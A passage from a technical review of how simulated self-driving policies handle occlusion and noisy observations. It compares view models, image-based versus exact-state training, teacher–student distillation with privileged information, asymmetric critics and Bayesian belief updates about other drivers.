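Most failures happened where drivers had to wait for one another or merge. The more often a vehicle's recorded path crossed other paths, the less often its simulated driver reached the goal. Occlusion may have contributed to these failures, but Vinitsky and colleagues did not train the same drivers with an unobstructed view, so how much it contributed is unknown.

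### GPUDrive and the drivers trained in it

Kazemkhani, Pandya and colleagues (2024), in *GPUDrive*, moved this kind of simulation onto graphics processors and reached 2.3 million driver steps per second, against a maximum of about 15,000 for Nocturne. Their simulator offers three kinds of view:

- a radius filter, which returns everything within a fixed distance and ignores occlusion;
- a simulated lidar, or laser scanner, which casts 3,000 rays in all directions;
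- a human-like cone, which casts 3,000 rays within 120 degrees and turns with the driver's head.

At 50 m, neighbouring lidar rays are about 10 cm apart and those of the cone about 3.5 cm, so several rays hit even a pedestrian at that distance. As in Nocturne, all objects count as equally tall, so a car blocks the view completely. Kazemkhani and colleagues call the radius filter "somewhat unphysical" and intend it mainly for debugging and quick tests. The filter is also slower, because it has to scan the list of nearby objects, whereas the graphics processor handles rays very efficiently. The lidar view ran about three times as fast, contrary to the common assumption that ignoring occlusion saves time.

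The best-known drivers from GPUDrive nevertheless use the radius filter. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025) let each driver see everything within 50 m but gave it no record of the past. The network had only about 50,000 parameters and trained for a day on one graphics processor. In 10,000 scenes it had not trained on, it reached 99.8% of its goals.

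This is a huge improvement on 71.7%, and it is tempting to treat the difference as the cost of occlusion. But almost everything else about the two experiments differs as well:

| | Nocturne drivers (2022) | GPUDrive drivers (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| View | 120° cone, 80 m, blocked by road users | all directions, 50 m, blocked by nothing |
| Memory | yes | none |
| Goal | within 1 m of the recorded end point, at nearly the recorded speed and heading | within 2 m of the recorded end point |
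| After a collision | vehicle removed | vehicle drives on and can still reach its goal |
| Training | 3 billion steps | 1 billion steps |
| Goals reached | 71.7% | 99.8% |
| Collisions and road departures | 20.3% | 0.75% |

The 2025 figures also include many vehicles that start so close to their goals that they barely need to move. With those vehicles excluded, the drivers reached 99.4% of goals, 0.5% collided and 0.6% left the road. About 9% of the test scenes contained at least one failure. The effect of the looser goal is also hard to interpret, because Nocturne's drivers got worse when Vinitsky and colleagues dropped the requirement to match the recorded speed. They reached only 64.9% of goals, and 29.3% collided.

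Training the same network in GPUDrive once with the radius filter and once with the cone could settle the question. Kazemkhani and colleagues compared only the speed of the two modes.

### Drawing the view from every car

*Pictura* (July 2026), from the French car-parts maker Valeo, describes a simulator that draws what four cameras on each vehicle would see. The simulator gives these images to the driving policy, Alberti, instead of a computed list of visible objects.

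The cameras sit about 1.5 m above the road and point forwards, backwards, and 55 degrees to the left and right. At each 0.1 s step, the program projects the surrounding scene onto each camera's image. The images are 96 by 54 pixels and have no textures or lighting. Vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians are boxes in different colours. Each face of a box has its own shade, and the brightness changes with distance, so a driver can tell from colour alone which way a car is pointing and roughly how far away it is. Lane markings get thinner with distance. A traffic light is a disc that only the drivers it applies to can see.

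Occlusion needs no separate rule here, because a near surface covers whatever is behind it. To block views, the designers lined the streets with walls, which imitate the limited visibility of a city, and put 32 parked cars in each episode. The parked cars can hide pedestrians and cyclists, and each group makes up about a tenth of the moving road users.

Alberti still receives some inputs as numbers: its own speed, size, steering angle, acceleration and speed limit, its next waypoints, and its conditioning. All of these are available to a real car. Rewards and random driving styles follow GIGAFLOW's, with an added penalty for speeding. A vehicle that crashes, leaves the road or runs a red light stops where it is and remains an obstacle for the rest of the episode. The policy uses only the current images, not earlier ones, and a single image shows where a car is but not how fast it is going.

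Alberti trained for 50 billion steps, or about 35 million km, on eight town maps from CARLA. For comparison, the designers trained two other drivers with the same network size, rewards and number of steps, but on lists of exact states. The first received the same kind of information as a GIGAFLOW driver. The second driver's list omitted the speeds of other road users, the driver's own distance from the lane centre and its angle to the lane, none of which a camera can measure directly. Both lists still included the positions of hidden cars.

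| | Exact states | Exact states, three items removed | Alberti (camera views) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CARLA maps, five-minute drives** | | | |
| Vehicles in an at-fault collision | 4.3% | 3.7% | 6.0% |
| Vehicles leaving the road | 2.7% | 2.0% | 1.8% |
| Vehicles running a red light | 0.9% | 0.9% | 5.8% |
| Goals reached per vehicle | 15.4 | 12.8 | 11.2 |
| **Layouts from Waymo recordings, up to a minute** | | | |
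| Vehicles in an at-fault collision | 1.5% | 2.9% | 0.6% |
| Vehicles leaving the road | 6.7% | 14.3% | 1.4% |
| Goals reached | 71.8% | 58.5% | 85.8% |

The CARLA rows are for medium traffic, with 120 road users on each map. On these familiar maps, Alberti, which learns from images, collides more often, reaches fewer goals and runs six times as many red lights. The designers suggest that it runs more red lights because a distant traffic light covers only a few pixels, while the other two drivers read the light's state directly. All of Alberti's scores were still improving when training ended.

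On the Waymo layouts, which none of the drivers had trained on, the order reverses. The designers attribute this to the format of the input. Roads from both sources look much the same once the simulator has drawn them, whereas a list contains raw lengths and spacings that differ between hand-made and recorded maps. The reversal should not be credited to occlusion. To get the best results from the two list-based drivers, the designers had to cut the Waymo road segments into 5 m pieces. The driver with the fullest list did better on these layouts than the one with three items missing, so extra information in itself did not hurt the transfer.

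### What Alberti does at a blind corner

Two experiments that compare Alberti with the driver given the full list of exact states provide more specific evidence on occlusion. In the first, the designers deleted one nearby road user from a frozen scene and measured how much each driver's probability of braking changed. They did this 88,000 times across 16 scenes and sorted the results by how much of the deleted road user had been visible. Alberti's reaction shrank as visibility fell and was necessarily zero for road users it could not see at all, since deleting a completely hidden car does not change any pixels. The exact-state driver's braking still changed when a fully hidden road user disappeared, which is direct evidence that it had learned to use information no camera could supply.

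The designers also moved a single pedestrian along a path that led behind a vehicle. Alberti's braking response peaked when the pedestrian was in full view about 20 m away and faded once the vehicle blocked the view. The other driver responded to the pedestrian throughout.

For the second experiment, the designers picked recorded moments in which a car approached a blind corner with an oncoming vehicle hidden behind it. Each driver took control of the car from the same state hundreds of times, while all other road users repeated their recorded movements. Alberti approached more slowly, so it was further from the hidden vehicle when that vehicle appeared. The two drivers then braked about equally hard, so Alberti had gained its safety margin before the hidden vehicle was visible.

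The designers' comparison with empty corners helps show whether Alberti is simply a slower driver, as its lower number of goals suggests it might be. When nothing was coming, the exact-state driver accelerated, so it had been adjusting its speed to a car it should not have known about. Alberti was equally cautious in both cases because the corners looked the same. In one example with a hidden car, Alberti stopped before the corner and crept forward until it could see, while the exact-state driver sped through the junction ahead of the car.

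The exact-state driver was not reckless in that example, because it had the other car's exact position and could judge that it would get through first. Without that information, the same manoeuvre would be risky. The experiment shows that Alberti has learned the right kind of caution, but it measured only speeds and distances. The designers report no crash rates for the corners, so we don't know how many collisions this caution would prevent.

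### The cost of drawing and the simplicity of the images

The obvious objection to simulating what drivers can see is that it slows training, and self-play needs billions of steps. Pictura reduces the drawing time with a custom renderer that runs on the same part of the graphics processor as the neural network. In a timing test, one round of training took 10.4 s, of which drawing took 1.1 s. A conventional graphics engine took 13.3 s to draw the same views. Drawing took about 10% of the round, but this somewhat understates its share, because the round includes 6.9 s for moving the vehicles, which normally happens in parallel on other processors. Drawing accounts for about a third of the graphics processor's own main work.

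The larger drawback is that a network needs more computing to process images than to process a short list. In *Argus*, the Valeo team's next system, Yin, Ramzi and colleagues (2026) trained a driver on similar drawn images for 5 million hours of simulated driving, or about 570 years, using some 2,100 hours of graphics-processor time. GIGAFLOW's run covered 9,500 years with roughly the same processor time.

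The Argus driver needed far less experience to drive well. In Pictura's own test on the CARLA maps, 0.2% of vehicles had an at-fault collision, compared with 6.0% for Alberti, and the driver covered 106 km per infraction instead of 12. It reached fewer goals, so some of this improvement may come from extra caution. The network, step length and amount of driving had also changed. Still, Alberti's higher collision rate does not seem to be an unavoidable result of driving from images.

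A second objection is that coloured boxes look nothing like a street, so a policy that can drive only from images of them still depends on unrealistic input. The Valeo team left this problem open in *Pictura* and addressed it in *Argus*. The method uses a large image network that has already learned, from more than a billion photographs, to group the pixels of a car or a pedestrian together whatever the lighting or weather. For each realistic camera image, the program also draws the same scene in coloured boxes. The image network is then trained to produce the same internal signals from the realistic image as the original driver produces from the boxes. The part of the network that makes driving decisions does not change.

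This allowed Yin and colleagues to make the comparison that matters most for the argument about hidden information. They trained one driver on drawn images and another on exact states, with the same self-play method, and then converted both to camera images in the same way. They tested them in AlpaSim, a simulator that reconstructs recorded streets in realistic detail, and in HUGSIM, which does the same with other recordings:

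| | Trained on drawn images | Trained on exact states |
|---|---|---|
| AlpaSim score with the original input | 88.8 | 90.9 |
| Share kept with camera images | 95% | 66% |
| HUGSIM score with the original input | 71.8 | 71.9 |
| Share kept with camera images | 97% | 75% |

The two drivers were about equally good when each used the kind of input it had trained on. With camera images, the exact-state driver lost a quarter to a third of its score, and the other lost almost nothing. Yin and colleagues say this is because the exact-state driver depends on things a camera cannot supply, such as hidden road users and precise speeds. That fits the result but can't be the whole explanation, because a list is also harder to match to a photograph than a drawing is. To separate the two causes, one would have to train a third driver on a list from which the simulator removes everything out of sight, as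 Nocturne does.

The conversion takes very little real footage. With 2.2 hours of camera images, the Argus driver scored 80.1 on AlpaSim. The best camera-based rival, which had learned by imitating 1,800 hours of human driving, scored 78.4. However, the camera images were reconstructions of real scenes, and Yin and colleagues have not yet tested the driver on a real car. Any mistakes in the labelled boxes and maps that the program uses to draw the matching cartoons also carry over to the driver.

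### Adding errors to the observation

Lines of sight determine which objects a driver receives information about, and observation noise makes that information less accurate. Most published experiments add noise only after training, so they measure how well a driver tolerates errors it was not trained on.

Simulated drivers can perform very badly when sensor errors are added after training. Keswani and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations*, trained drivers on 5,000 Waymo scenes with a simulated lidar that gives 120 readings within a 50 m range. The training methods limit the driver's total penalty, which grows by 2 points each time it collides or leaves the road. They then added Gaussian noise, random errors that follow a bell curve, to the readings and tested the drivers on 500 Waymo scenes at each noise level. For one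 widely used method, constrained policy optimization, the average penalty per scene rose from about 2 without noise to more than 10, even at relatively low noise levels.

The same method kept the cost below 3 at every noise level once the driver also received a prediction of how soon it would next commit a violation. A second small network makes this prediction from the same readings, so it adds no new information about the scene, but it seems to steady the driver. At a noise level of 10% of the sensor's range, the driver's actions varied far less with the prediction than without it. Part of the benefit may come from caution, since the driver with the prediction also reached fewer destinations in the noise-free test, 82% compared with 88% without it.

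In that study, Keswani and Bhattacharyya analysed the driver's actions at two noise levels, 1% and 10% of the range. If the readings scale linearly with distance, these correspond to errors of 0.5 m and 5 m per ray, whereas a good automotive lidar measures distance to within a few centimetres. The experiment is therefore better understood as a stress test than as a model of the sensor.

Other drivers lose performance more gradually. *CoPark* (2026) trained a self-play driver for car parks on exact observations. When errors were added to the position and heading of the other cars, its success rate fell by 1.2 percentage points at a low noise level, 3.5 at a medium one and 9.1 at a high one. Collisions between vehicles rose from 2.4% to 5.6%. *REINS* (2026) sets noise as a percentage of each variable's normal spread. Its highway planner's collision rate rose from 5.7% without noise to 5.9%,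 6.5% and 8.1% at noise levels of 2.5%, 5% and 10%, while the rate for a rival planner, Plan-R1, rose from 12.8% to 19.9%. Losing 5% of the frames raised the two rates to 6.9% and 16.5%. *REINS* attributes its planner's tolerance to simulating several steps ahead before each action and not relying on a single reading.

*Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) measured how observation errors affect the controls rather than crashes. Random disturbances of 0.05 in the observation shifted its driver's actions by at most 0.15, while a rival's sometimes shifted by more than 0.2. Shifts of this size may not cause an accident, but passengers would notice them.

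These experiments all test tolerance of noise and provide little evidence on whether training with noise helps. *Energy-Aware Path Following* (2026) comes closer to testing that. An electric car learned to follow a path from observations containing noise with a standard deviation of 0.02. In tests, its accuracy did not suffer until the noise exceeded that level, and it deteriorated sharply beyond 0.05. At 0.01, its average error was very slightly lower than with no noise (0.308 m instead of 0.314 m). Training with noise thus seems to give tolerance up to about the training level, or slightly above it. But the task involved no traffic, and there was no version trained without noise for comparison.

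These studies share the weakness of adding Gaussian noise that changes at random from one step to the next, so an error to the left soon gives way to an error to the right. The chance that ten independent errors in a row all point left is about one in a thousand. Real sensor errors are more persistent. Rain can distort a lidar scan for minutes, and a tracking program may confuse two cars until they separate. Keswani and Bhattacharyya acknowledge that they did not test such errors, as does the *REINS* paper.

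A driver that performs well under Gaussian noise may still fail when the same small error lasts for two seconds. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a search for noise that would make a commercial driving system crash when another car cut in front of it. The noise caused a collision only when it leaned steadily to the left, and a pattern found this way caused a collision in all 100 episodes of a further test on other cut-ins. Independent noise would almost never produce such a pattern, so some testers instead fit their error models to recordings from real sensors.

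## The case for training with full information and removing it later

A driver that learns from images by trial and error has to learn to interpret the images and to drive at the same time. The reward does little to help it interpret images, because a car that hits a lorry gets the same penalty whether it failed to recognise the lorry or recognised it and braked too late. Researchers can separate the two tasks in a simulator, which already stores the exact state of the scene. They first train a small policy, the teacher, on exact states, which is quick. A larger camera-based policy, the student, then learns to reproduce the teacher's decisions from images of the same scenes. Only the student has to drive a real car, so the teacher can use this privileged information.

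### Learning by cheating

*Learning by cheating* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) brought this two-stage method to city driving and gave it its nickname. The teacher received an overhead map showing lanes, traffic lights, vehicles and pedestrians, and learned by copying four hours of driving by a hand-coded autopilot. The student received the picture from one forward-facing camera, its own speed and a command such as "turn left". Each policy chose the points the car should pass through next, and a simple controller steered towards them.

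Chen and colleagues give several reasons why a student that copies a teacher, itself trained to copy the autopilot, should drive better than one that copies the autopilot directly from camera images. The teacher learns faster because it sees a compact overhead map, which the program can rotate or shift to create examples in which the car has drifted towards the kerb. A recording of the autopilot covers only the situations the autopilot met, whereas the teacher can supply a decision in any situation. The program can also get the teacher's decision under every command at once, so one junction yields examples of turning left, turning right and going straight on.

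The student was the first to complete every task in the original CARLA benchmark, although that benchmark did not count collisions as failures. On a stricter benchmark, NoCrash, it beat the previous best success rate in dense traffic by 18 percentage points. In most conditions, it committed about a tenth as many infractions as the best earlier system.

### Teaching a camera-based driver in Gigapixel

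Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) combined the two-stage method with self-play in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*. Their simulator, Gigapixel, draws each car's camera views with road users as plain boxes and lane markings as thin strips. It starts from 335,000 recorded scenes of 20 s each. Pedestrians and cyclists repeat their recorded movements, and policies control the vehicles.

The teacher is a rebuilt GIGAFLOW driver with 2.7 million parameters. Like the original, it receives its neighbours' exact positions and speeds, even when something blocks the view, but not their goals. It trained with reinforcement learning for 25 billion steps, or about 240 years of driving, in one day on eight GPUs.

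The student, a much larger network, then gradually takes over every vehicle in the drawn scenes. It would crash constantly early on, so the teacher makes all the decisions at first, and its share falls to zero over the first 125 million steps.

In each scene the student reaches, the simulator makes a copy, and the teacher drives all the vehicles in the copy for four seconds. The path it takes with each vehicle becomes the student's target for that vehicle. The designers discard paths that contain a collision or leave the road, and they give turns five times the weight of straight driving. In the simpler version of the student, which plans a single path, training minimises

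$$\mathbb{E}_{S}\,\mathbb{E}_{i}\,\big\lVert \pi_\theta(o_i) - \tau_i \big\rVert_1$$

where $S$ is a scene that the student's own driving produced, $i$ is one of its vehicles, $o_i$ is that vehicle's camera view and $\tau_i$ is the teacher's path. The double bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences between the two paths.

Researchers call this procedure DAgger (dataset aggregation). A student that practises only on the teacher's own driving never learns to recover from its own mistakes, because the teacher doesn't make them. In Gigapixel, such a student stopped improving after about 100 million steps. Letting the student drive every vehicle, instead of one among recorded cars, also helped, since each scene then yields many examples.

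The last stage adapts the student to real cameras, much as the Valeo team did with the Argus driver. Rowe and colleagues used about 100,000 real camera frames, each paired with a drawing of the same moment, and matched both the planned paths and the network's internal signals. When they didn't match the internal signals, the student's score on the HUGSIM benchmark fell from 33.2 to 18.5.

The student needed 150 million steps, or about half a year of driving. In a separate test with a smaller network, copying the teacher took about 1/3,000 as many steps to reach a given driving score as reward training from images. The three stages together took about 530 GPU-hours.

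### Scores against planners trained on human driving

Rowe and colleagues used an existing planner, DrivoR, as their student so they could compare it with the same planner trained to copy human drivers. The full version of DrivoR proposes 64 paths and uses an extra part of the network, the scoring head, to pick one. The regression version plans only one path. *DriveZero* (2026), from the carmaker Xiaomi, describes a newer teacher–student system whose student trains on recorded camera frames and never drives in a simulator.

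HUGSIM multiplies the share of the route completed by a score for safety and comfort. In NAVSIM-v2, the planner commits to a four-second path, first from the recorded position of the car and then from positions shifted away from it. Both scores run from 0 to 100:

| Planner | Learned its paths from | HUGSIM | NAVSIM-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrivoR, single path | human drivers | 20.7 | 25.5 |
| Gigapixel, single path | teacher | 33.2 | 29.5 |
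| DrivoR, 64 paths | human drivers | 35.7 | 48.3 |
| Gigapixel, 64 paths | teacher | 38.5 | 50.1 |
| DrivoR, 64 paths, extra simulated scenes | human drivers and simulation | 38.1 | 54.7 |
| DriveZero | teacher | 39.4 | 51.5 |
| DriveZero, extra simulated scenes | teacher | 46.6 | 57.1 |

In both matched pairs, the planner that copied a simulated teacher beat the one that copied people. The advantage on NAVSIM-v2 came from the shifted positions, where the full Gigapixel student scored 63.5 and its human-trained counterpart 59.4. From the recorded positions, the human-trained planner was ahead, 80.9 to 77.8. This pattern would be expected if the student benefits mainly from practice at recovering from mistakes.

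The human-trained planner also outscored the Gigapixel student, 32.5 to 21.6, on HUGSIM's hardest scenarios, in which other cars behave aggressively. Rowe and colleagues found that the human-trained planner drove fast and so outran the aggressive cars, while their student yielded to them and often got stuck. Across the whole benchmark, the human-trained planner's collisions averaged 5.27 m/s and the student's averaged 1.95 m/s, so the student's lower score partly reflects safer driving.

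*DriveZero* directly compares the two sources of supervision on an earlier NAVSIM benchmark. Training on human paths gave a score of 93.92 and training on the teacher's paths gave 93.61, so the teacher's paths alone were no better. Also training on the teacher's paths to other destinations from the same starting point raised the score to 94.41. Chen and colleagues described this advantage in 2019. A human recording can't provide it because it shows only the one path the driver took.

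### The hidden child

The central objection to the method is that the teacher's decisions depend on things the student can't see. Suppose a car approaches a parked van at 10 m/s. In 10% of such cases, a child is standing behind the van, about to run out. The teacher has the child's position and stops. In the other 90%, it drives past at 10 m/s. The camera images are identical, so the student has to choose one speed $v$ for all of them. If training minimises the average squared error, the student's loss is

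$$L(v) = 0.9\,(v-10)^2 + 0.1\,(v-0)^2, \qquad L'(v) = 2\,(v-9)$$

which is smallest at $v = 9$ m/s. The student drives past the van at 9 m/s whether or not a child is there.

That is a bad decision, even though it is the average of two sensible ones. Suppose the child appears 8 m ahead of a car that needs 0.3 s to react and brakes at 5 m/s². From 9 m/s, the car needs 10.8 m to stop, so it hits the child at about 19 km/h.

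Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, proved what a student learns in general when it copies a better-informed teacher by the usual method of matching the probabilities of the teacher's actions. It learns the average of those probabilities over all the situations that look the same to the student. If the teacher stops for a child in 10% of those situations and goes in the rest, the student learns to stop with a probability of 10%, whether or not the child is there.

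The result is worse with absolute error, the loss in the formula for Gigapixel's single-path student. The loss for the van is $0.9\,|v-10| + 0.1\,|v|$, which equals 1.8 at 9 m/s and 1 at 10 m/s. The student learns to drive at the teacher's most common speed, 10 m/s, and the child has no influence on that speed. Chen and colleagues also used absolute error.

More data does not reduce the error. The best choice of $v$, 9 m/s, still leaves a squared error of 9, which is the variance of the teacher's speed among cases that look alike. The student's estimate of the best speed would typically be off by 0.3 m/s with 100 examples and by 0.003 m/s with a million, so extra data only makes that estimate more precise. DAgger doesn't remove the error either, because it changes which scenes the teacher labels, and the teacher still has the child's position in all of them.

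A student that learns from reward under its own view doesn't have to match a teacher's speed, and occasional collisions give it a reason to slow down. From 7.5 m/s, it can stop within 7.9 m, just short of the child. If the risky stretch is 20 m long, slowing down adds two thirds of a second, which in GIGAFLOW lowers the reward by about 0.2% of the reward for reaching the goal. A 10% risk of a collision penalty of 1 lowers the expected reward by 0.1, or fifty times as much. The student therefore drives past every such van at 7.5 m/s. The teacher never uses that speed, because for it 7.5 m/s is always either too fast or needlessly slow.

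A teacher with full information also never demonstrates how to gather it. Weihs and colleagues illustrate this with a room of four doors. One has a code lock and a reward of 1 behind it. The other three open freely, but one hides a reward of 2 and the other two a penalty of 2 each, and their order changes every time. The teacher can see where the 2 is and goes straight there. A student that copies it without seeing behind the doors opens one of the three at random and loses two thirds of a point on average, when it could have learned the code. Similarly, a teacher that can already see around a blind corner has no reason to creep forward.

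How much this matters in practice is harder to say. Rowe and colleagues acknowledge that some of the teacher's decisions can't be recovered from images when something blocks the view. Yet their student beat the planners trained on human driving in most of their comparisons, even though copying human drivers, who had roughly the same view as the student, should involve less of this error. The student probably did better because few benchmark scenes depend on a hidden road user, while recovery from small mistakes matters in nearly all of them. However, Yin and colleagues' exact-state driver coped much worse with the switch to camera images than their image-trained one. *Pictura* avoids the problem by training from drawn views without a teacher.

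### Taking information away from the teacher

One remedy is to give the teacher a view closer to the student's. Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025), in *LEAD*, tested this in CARLA. Their teacher, or expert, is a handwritten program that reads the simulator's exact state, and their student is an existing planner that uses cameras and lidar. They changed the expert in several ways:

- It ignores road users outside the student's camera view, such as a pedestrian behind the car. Weather and time of day affect which road users count as visible.
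- It reacts only to traffic lights that are within the camera's field of view.
- It drives no faster than the typical speed of nearby traffic, because the student may not have seen the speed-limit sign.
- It brakes for nearby visible hazards, instead of relying on exact speeds and accelerations to predict a collision.
- It drives more slowly at night and in heavy rain.
- When it turns across oncoming traffic, it treats the oncoming vehicles as larger than they are.

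Nguyen and colleagues then trained the same student twice, on equal amounts of driving by the original expert and by the altered one:

| | Original expert | Altered expert |
|---|---|---|
| Student's score, Longest6 v2 (routes of about 2 km) | 22.5 | 34.1 |
| Student's score, Bench2Drive (routes of about 150 m) | 83.6 | 84.9 |
| Expert's own score, Longest6 v2 | 73 | 73 |
| Expert's own score, Bench2Drive | 97.0 | 96.8 |

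The student improved by half on the long routes and slightly on the short ones. Long routes give the student more chances to lose points, since each infraction multiplies the score by a penalty. The experts' scores barely differ, so an earlier developer who judged them by how well they drove would have had no reason to prefer the altered one. The altered expert completed 93% of the long routes on average, compared with 100% for the original.

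The gain is large compared with the spread between training runs, which was 4.4 points for the old data and 1.5 for the new. But Nguyen and colleagues made all six changes together, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain came from hiding information and how much from general caution. The expert's caution is also handwritten, and nobody knows whether a driver with the student's view would slow down in the rain to the same speed. Nguyen and colleagues say that the method needs tuning by people who know the domain, and that its value for teachers that learned to drive is an open question.

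Hiding things from the expert did not close the gap either. Even after further changes to the student, including a clearer description of its route, more training data and radar, its best score on the long routes was 62, 11 points below the expert's. Nguyen and colleagues attribute much of the remaining gap to errors that build up when a student learns only from recorded driving.

Gigapixel applies the same remedy on a smaller scale. Its teacher receives only a rough instruction, such as "left" or "straight", instead of an exact destination, because the student receives nothing more precise.

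### When copying is good enough

Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, asked when a student that copies a teacher does as well as one that learns from reward. They compared the two on simulated walking robots with camera input. When the robots' movements were fully predictable, a student trained to copy with DAgger did best on all three tasks and learned faster. As the researchers added larger random errors to the robots' motor commands, reward training overtook copying.

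Their theory explains why. Suppose a sensor gives a misleading reading in 1% of time steps. If the world changes predictably, the student can use earlier readings to correct a bad one, and its estimate of the true state soon becomes almost as accurate as the teacher's. If the state changes at random at every step, earlier readings are useless. The student then makes a different decision from the teacher in about 1% of steps, so its chance of matching the teacher for 100 steps in a row is only 37%. Reward training avoids this problem because it optimizes the action for the given reading instead of matching a teacher.

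Driving lies somewhere in between. A car's motion over the next second is fairly predictable, and a neighbour that disappears behind a lorry usually comes out on the other side. But earlier images will not show a child standing behind a van if the child was there before the car arrived. Song and colleagues did not test driving, but their results suggest that copying would work well for most of it and fail in the cases that matter most for safety.

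They also found an easy improvement. For robots with moderate motor error, the best teacher had trained with larger errors than the student would face. Such a teacher can't rely on precise control, so it probably acts more consistently across similar situations, and averaging its actions then does less harm. In the van example, a teacher that allowed for unreliable brakes might pass at 7 m/s instead of 10. The benefit disappeared when the robots' movements were predictable.

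### Adding reward to the student's training

Another remedy is to let the student copy only where copying makes sense. Weihs and colleagues train an extra policy that tries to predict the teacher's action from the student's view. Where it succeeds, the student imitates the teacher, and where it fails, the student learns from reward. The loss in state $s$ is

$$w(s)\cdot L_{\text{copy}}(s) + \big(1-w(s)\big)\cdot L_{\text{reward}}(s)$$

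with a weight $w$ that falls from 1 towards 0 as the prediction gets worse. This beat pure copying, pure reward training and fixed mixtures of the two on a range of tasks, mostly simple grid worlds and indoor navigation.

The van example exposes a weakness in the basic version. The extra policy would learn to predict "go" with 90% probability. Its mismatch with the teacher, on the usual logarithmic measure, is only 0.11 when there is no child but 2.3 when there is one. So the student would still mostly copy "go" in nine cases out of ten, and would learn from reward mainly in the tenth. Weihs and colleagues mention an alternative that uses the largest mismatch among all situations that look alike, which would switch off copying in all of them.

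The scoring heads in Gigapixel and *DriveZero* similarly learn from camera images to predict how a rule-based score would rate each proposed path, including whether it would cause a collision. A scoring head could therefore learn that passing a van at 10 m/s sometimes leads to a collision. But it can choose only among the proposed paths, which come from a teacher that never passed at 7.5 m/s. In Gigapixel, the version with 64 paths and a scoring head scored 50.1 on NAVSIM-v2, while the single-path version scored 29.5. The human-trained planner gained about as much from the same addition, so the improvement can't come mainly from solving the problem of hidden information.

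### Critics that see more than the driver

Reward training can also use privileged information. Most methods train a second network, the critic, alongside the policy to estimate how much reward a driver can expect from a given situation. The program uses this estimate to compute the advantage of each action, and the policy doesn't need the critic after training. The critic's input can therefore include the position of a hidden child even though the policy's input does not.

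Take the van again. Suppose that passing at 7.5 m/s is worth 0.998 in every case, and that passing at 10 m/s is worth 1 without a child and −1 with one. An untrained policy picks each speed half the time. The table gives the advantage of choosing 10 m/s, as computed with two different critics:

| | Critic with the driver's view | Critic with the child's position |
|---|---|---|
| No child (90% of cases) | +0.101 | +0.001 |
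| Child (10% of cases) | −1.899 | −0.999 |
| Average | −0.099 | −0.099 |

Both critics push the policy away from 10 m/s equally hard on average, so the policy learns the same caution with either. The better-informed critic halves the variance of the updates, so the policy needs fewer samples.

Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan (2025), in *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms*, proved a version of this benefit for linear critics. Their upper bound on the error of an ordinary critic contains extra terms, which arise when the policy's memory can't tell different situations apart. Those terms vanish for a critic that also receives the true state. The critic still needs the policy's memory, because earlier research they review showed that a critic with the state alone can push the policy in the wrong direction.

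*Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (Ebi, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) showed that the critic can use any extra signal that depends on the state, rather than the full state, and the updates will still be correct on average. In the paper's experiments, well-chosen partial signals matched or beat the full state. For a driving simulator, this suggests that a critic might need information only about the hidden road users near the car's path. The experiments used standard test problems and synthetic environments, so the size of the benefit for a camera-based driver is unknown.

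A privileged critic avoids the averaging error, but the policy must again learn by trial and error from images, which takes the computation that the two-stage method was meant to save. The Argus driver, which learned that way from rendered images, used about four times as much GPU time as all three stages of Gigapixel combined, though the networks and the amount of driving also differed.

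## The case for explicit reasoning about what is hidden

A neural-network driver's caution is encoded in many weights that nobody can interpret individually. Engineers can observe that Alberti, the image-based policy from *Pictura*, slows down before a blind corner, but they can't look up the probability of a hidden car at that moment, because the network doesn't store it as a separate value.

Some researchers would rather have the car's software keep an explicit estimate of what is probably hidden from view and plan with it. If the car brakes beside a parked van, an engineer can find in its log the probability of a hidden pedestrian that led it to brake, and judge whether that number was sensible.

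Most of this work uses the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a partially observable stochastic game with only one decision-maker, the ego vehicle. The other road users follow a behaviour model that engineers wrote or fitted beforehand, and a driver's goal or style is an unknown parameter of that model.

### Updating a belief from observed motion

*GNN-Accelerated Mixed-Integer Dual MPC for Interactive Driving* (2026) gives the update in a typical form. The ego vehicle computes another car's acceleration $u$ from two speed readings. It then revises its belief $b$ about the other driver's hidden setting $\theta$ by Bayes' rule:

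$$b_{\text{new}}(\theta) = \frac{\rho_\theta(u)\, b(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} \rho_{\theta'}(u)\, b(\theta')}$$

Here $\rho_\theta(u)$ is the probability density of the acceleration $u$ for a driver with setting $\theta$. It is a bell curve centred on the acceleration that the behaviour model predicts.

Suppose the ego vehicle waits in a side road while a car approaches on the main road at 12 m/s. At this junction, 30% of cars turn into the side road and 70% go straight on. On average, drivers who turn off brake at 2 m/s² and drivers who go straight hold their speed, with a standard deviation of 1 m/s² in each group. Half a second later the car has slowed to 11.25 m/s, so its acceleration was −1.5 m/s².

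| | Turns off | Goes straight on |
|---|---|---|
| Belief before | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Height of the bell curve at −1.5 m/s², relative to its peak | 0.882 | 0.325 |
| Product of the two | 0.265 | 0.227 |
| Belief after (product divided by the sum, 0.492) | 0.54 | 0.46 |

Another half second of the same braking raises the probability of turning off to 0.76, and a third half second raises it to 0.90. In the earlier calculation, with a crash penalty of 10, a driver crossing another car's path could go only if the risk was below 0.009. The risk falls that low after six half-second readings, or three seconds, by which time the other car has slowed to 7.5 m/s.

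The figure of 0.009 is reliable only if the model behind it is accurate. A driver who slows down to look for a house number produces the same six readings, and the formula counts each one as new evidence for a turn. Because the model doesn't include this possibility, the formula assigns a high probability to a turn the driver doesn't intend to make.

Drivers also change their minds. Brown and colleagues note in their survey that a belief updated step by step can use old information, but that this information may be slow to lose its influence. In the example, if the belief in "goes straight on" had reached 0.999 and the driver then decided to turn, it would take seven readings for turning to become more probable. The usual remedy is to stop any probability from falling to zero. With a floor of 0.05, three readings are enough. A model can also recompute the belief at each step from only the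 last few observations, but noise then affects it more.

### Choosing the action that is best on average

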